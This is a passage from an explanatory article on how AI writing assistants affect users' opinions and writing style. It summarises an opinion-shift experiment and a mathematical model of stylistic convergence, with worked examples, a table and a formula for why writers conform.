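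Experiments with slanted assistants did measure opinions and found a shift in the average, but such a shift needn't make people agree more. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 35 per cent of people who wrote alone said that social media is good for society and 33 per cent said that it is not. Two of them chosen at random would therefore give opposite answers about 23 per cent of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.33). The assistants changed which side was larger but barely reduced this figure, which was about 23 per cent among people who used the favourable assistant and 21 per cent among those who used the critical one.

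### A mathematical model of convergence

Experiments last minutes or hours, so researchers have used mathematical models to explore what might happen over years. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how writers' styles change when they keep using AI. The model covers wording and style, not arguments or opinions.

It represents a style as a set of probabilities, such as how often a person writes "but" and how often "however". Each writer i has a current style pᵢ and a fixed preferred style rᵢ, and the AI has a style q. In every round, the writer's style moves part of the way towards a mixture of the preferred style and the AI's:

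new pᵢ = (1 − α) pᵢ + α [(1 − λ) rᵢ + λq]

The number α is how fast a writer's habits change, and λ is how strongly the writer conforms to the AI. Both are between 0 and 1. If the AI's style q stays fixed and α is above zero, a writer whose preferred style is rᵢ eventually settles at (1 − λ) rᵢ + λq. If everyone has the same λ, the gap between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles. Their styles become identical only if λ is 1 or they preferred the same style to begin with.

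Suppose Ana uses "but" instead of "however" 90 per cent of the time, Ben 30 per cent and their AI 20 per cent. If λ is 0.5, Ana ends up at 55 per cent and Ben at 25 per cent, so the gap falls from 60 points to 30. If α is 0.2, the gap is 54 points after one round and about 33 after ten.

The developer might also retrain the AI on what Ana and Ben write, much as a search engine counts searches that its own suggestions prompted. The AI's style then moves towards 60 per cent, the average of their preferred styles. Ana and Ben could also each have a personal AI. In the last row of the table, two-thirds of the new data for each AI comes from its own user and one-third from the average of both.

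| Kind of AI | Ana's use of "but" | Ben's use of "but" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained on both writers | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Personal, retrained | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45 points |

Retraining the shared AI changes the style that Ana and Ben move toward, but it leaves the gap between them at 30 points. If the writers conformed to different degrees, retraining could also change the gap. Personalization preserves more of the difference, and if each personal AI learned only from its own user, the gap would return to 60 points.

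Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why people would conform. In a simplified version where all writers have the same incentives, b is the reward for sounding like the AI, c is the cost of giving up one's own style, and θ is the value of standing out from others. If b is larger than θ, each writer does best by choosing:

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

With b = 3, θ = 1 and c = 2, each writer chooses λ = 0.5, but the group would do better with λ = 1/3. When one writer conforms, the others also become less distinctive, and no writer takes that loss into account when choosing. If standing out has no value (θ = 0), the two values of λ are the same, so convergence does no harm. The formula assumes that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's.

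The model leaves out many other influences on style, including colleagues, editors and books, and it keeps each writer's preferred style fixed. People who learned to write with AI might come to prefer its style, and then the differences that the model preserves could disappear too.

No one has measured any of the model's parameters. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the mechanisms, not as estimates. The editing experiment by Sourati and colleagues allows a rough guess at λ for a single edit. In the model, variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)², so a fall of 21 to 50 per cent corresponds to a λ between about 0.11 and 0.29. But that describes what an AI does to a finished text, whereas the model concerns what writers do after months of exposure. To estimate α, researchers would have to follow the same writers over time and regularly collect work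 written without AI. The study of spoken language suggests that α is above zero for at least a few words, but counts for a whole population can't show how fast any one person's style is changing.
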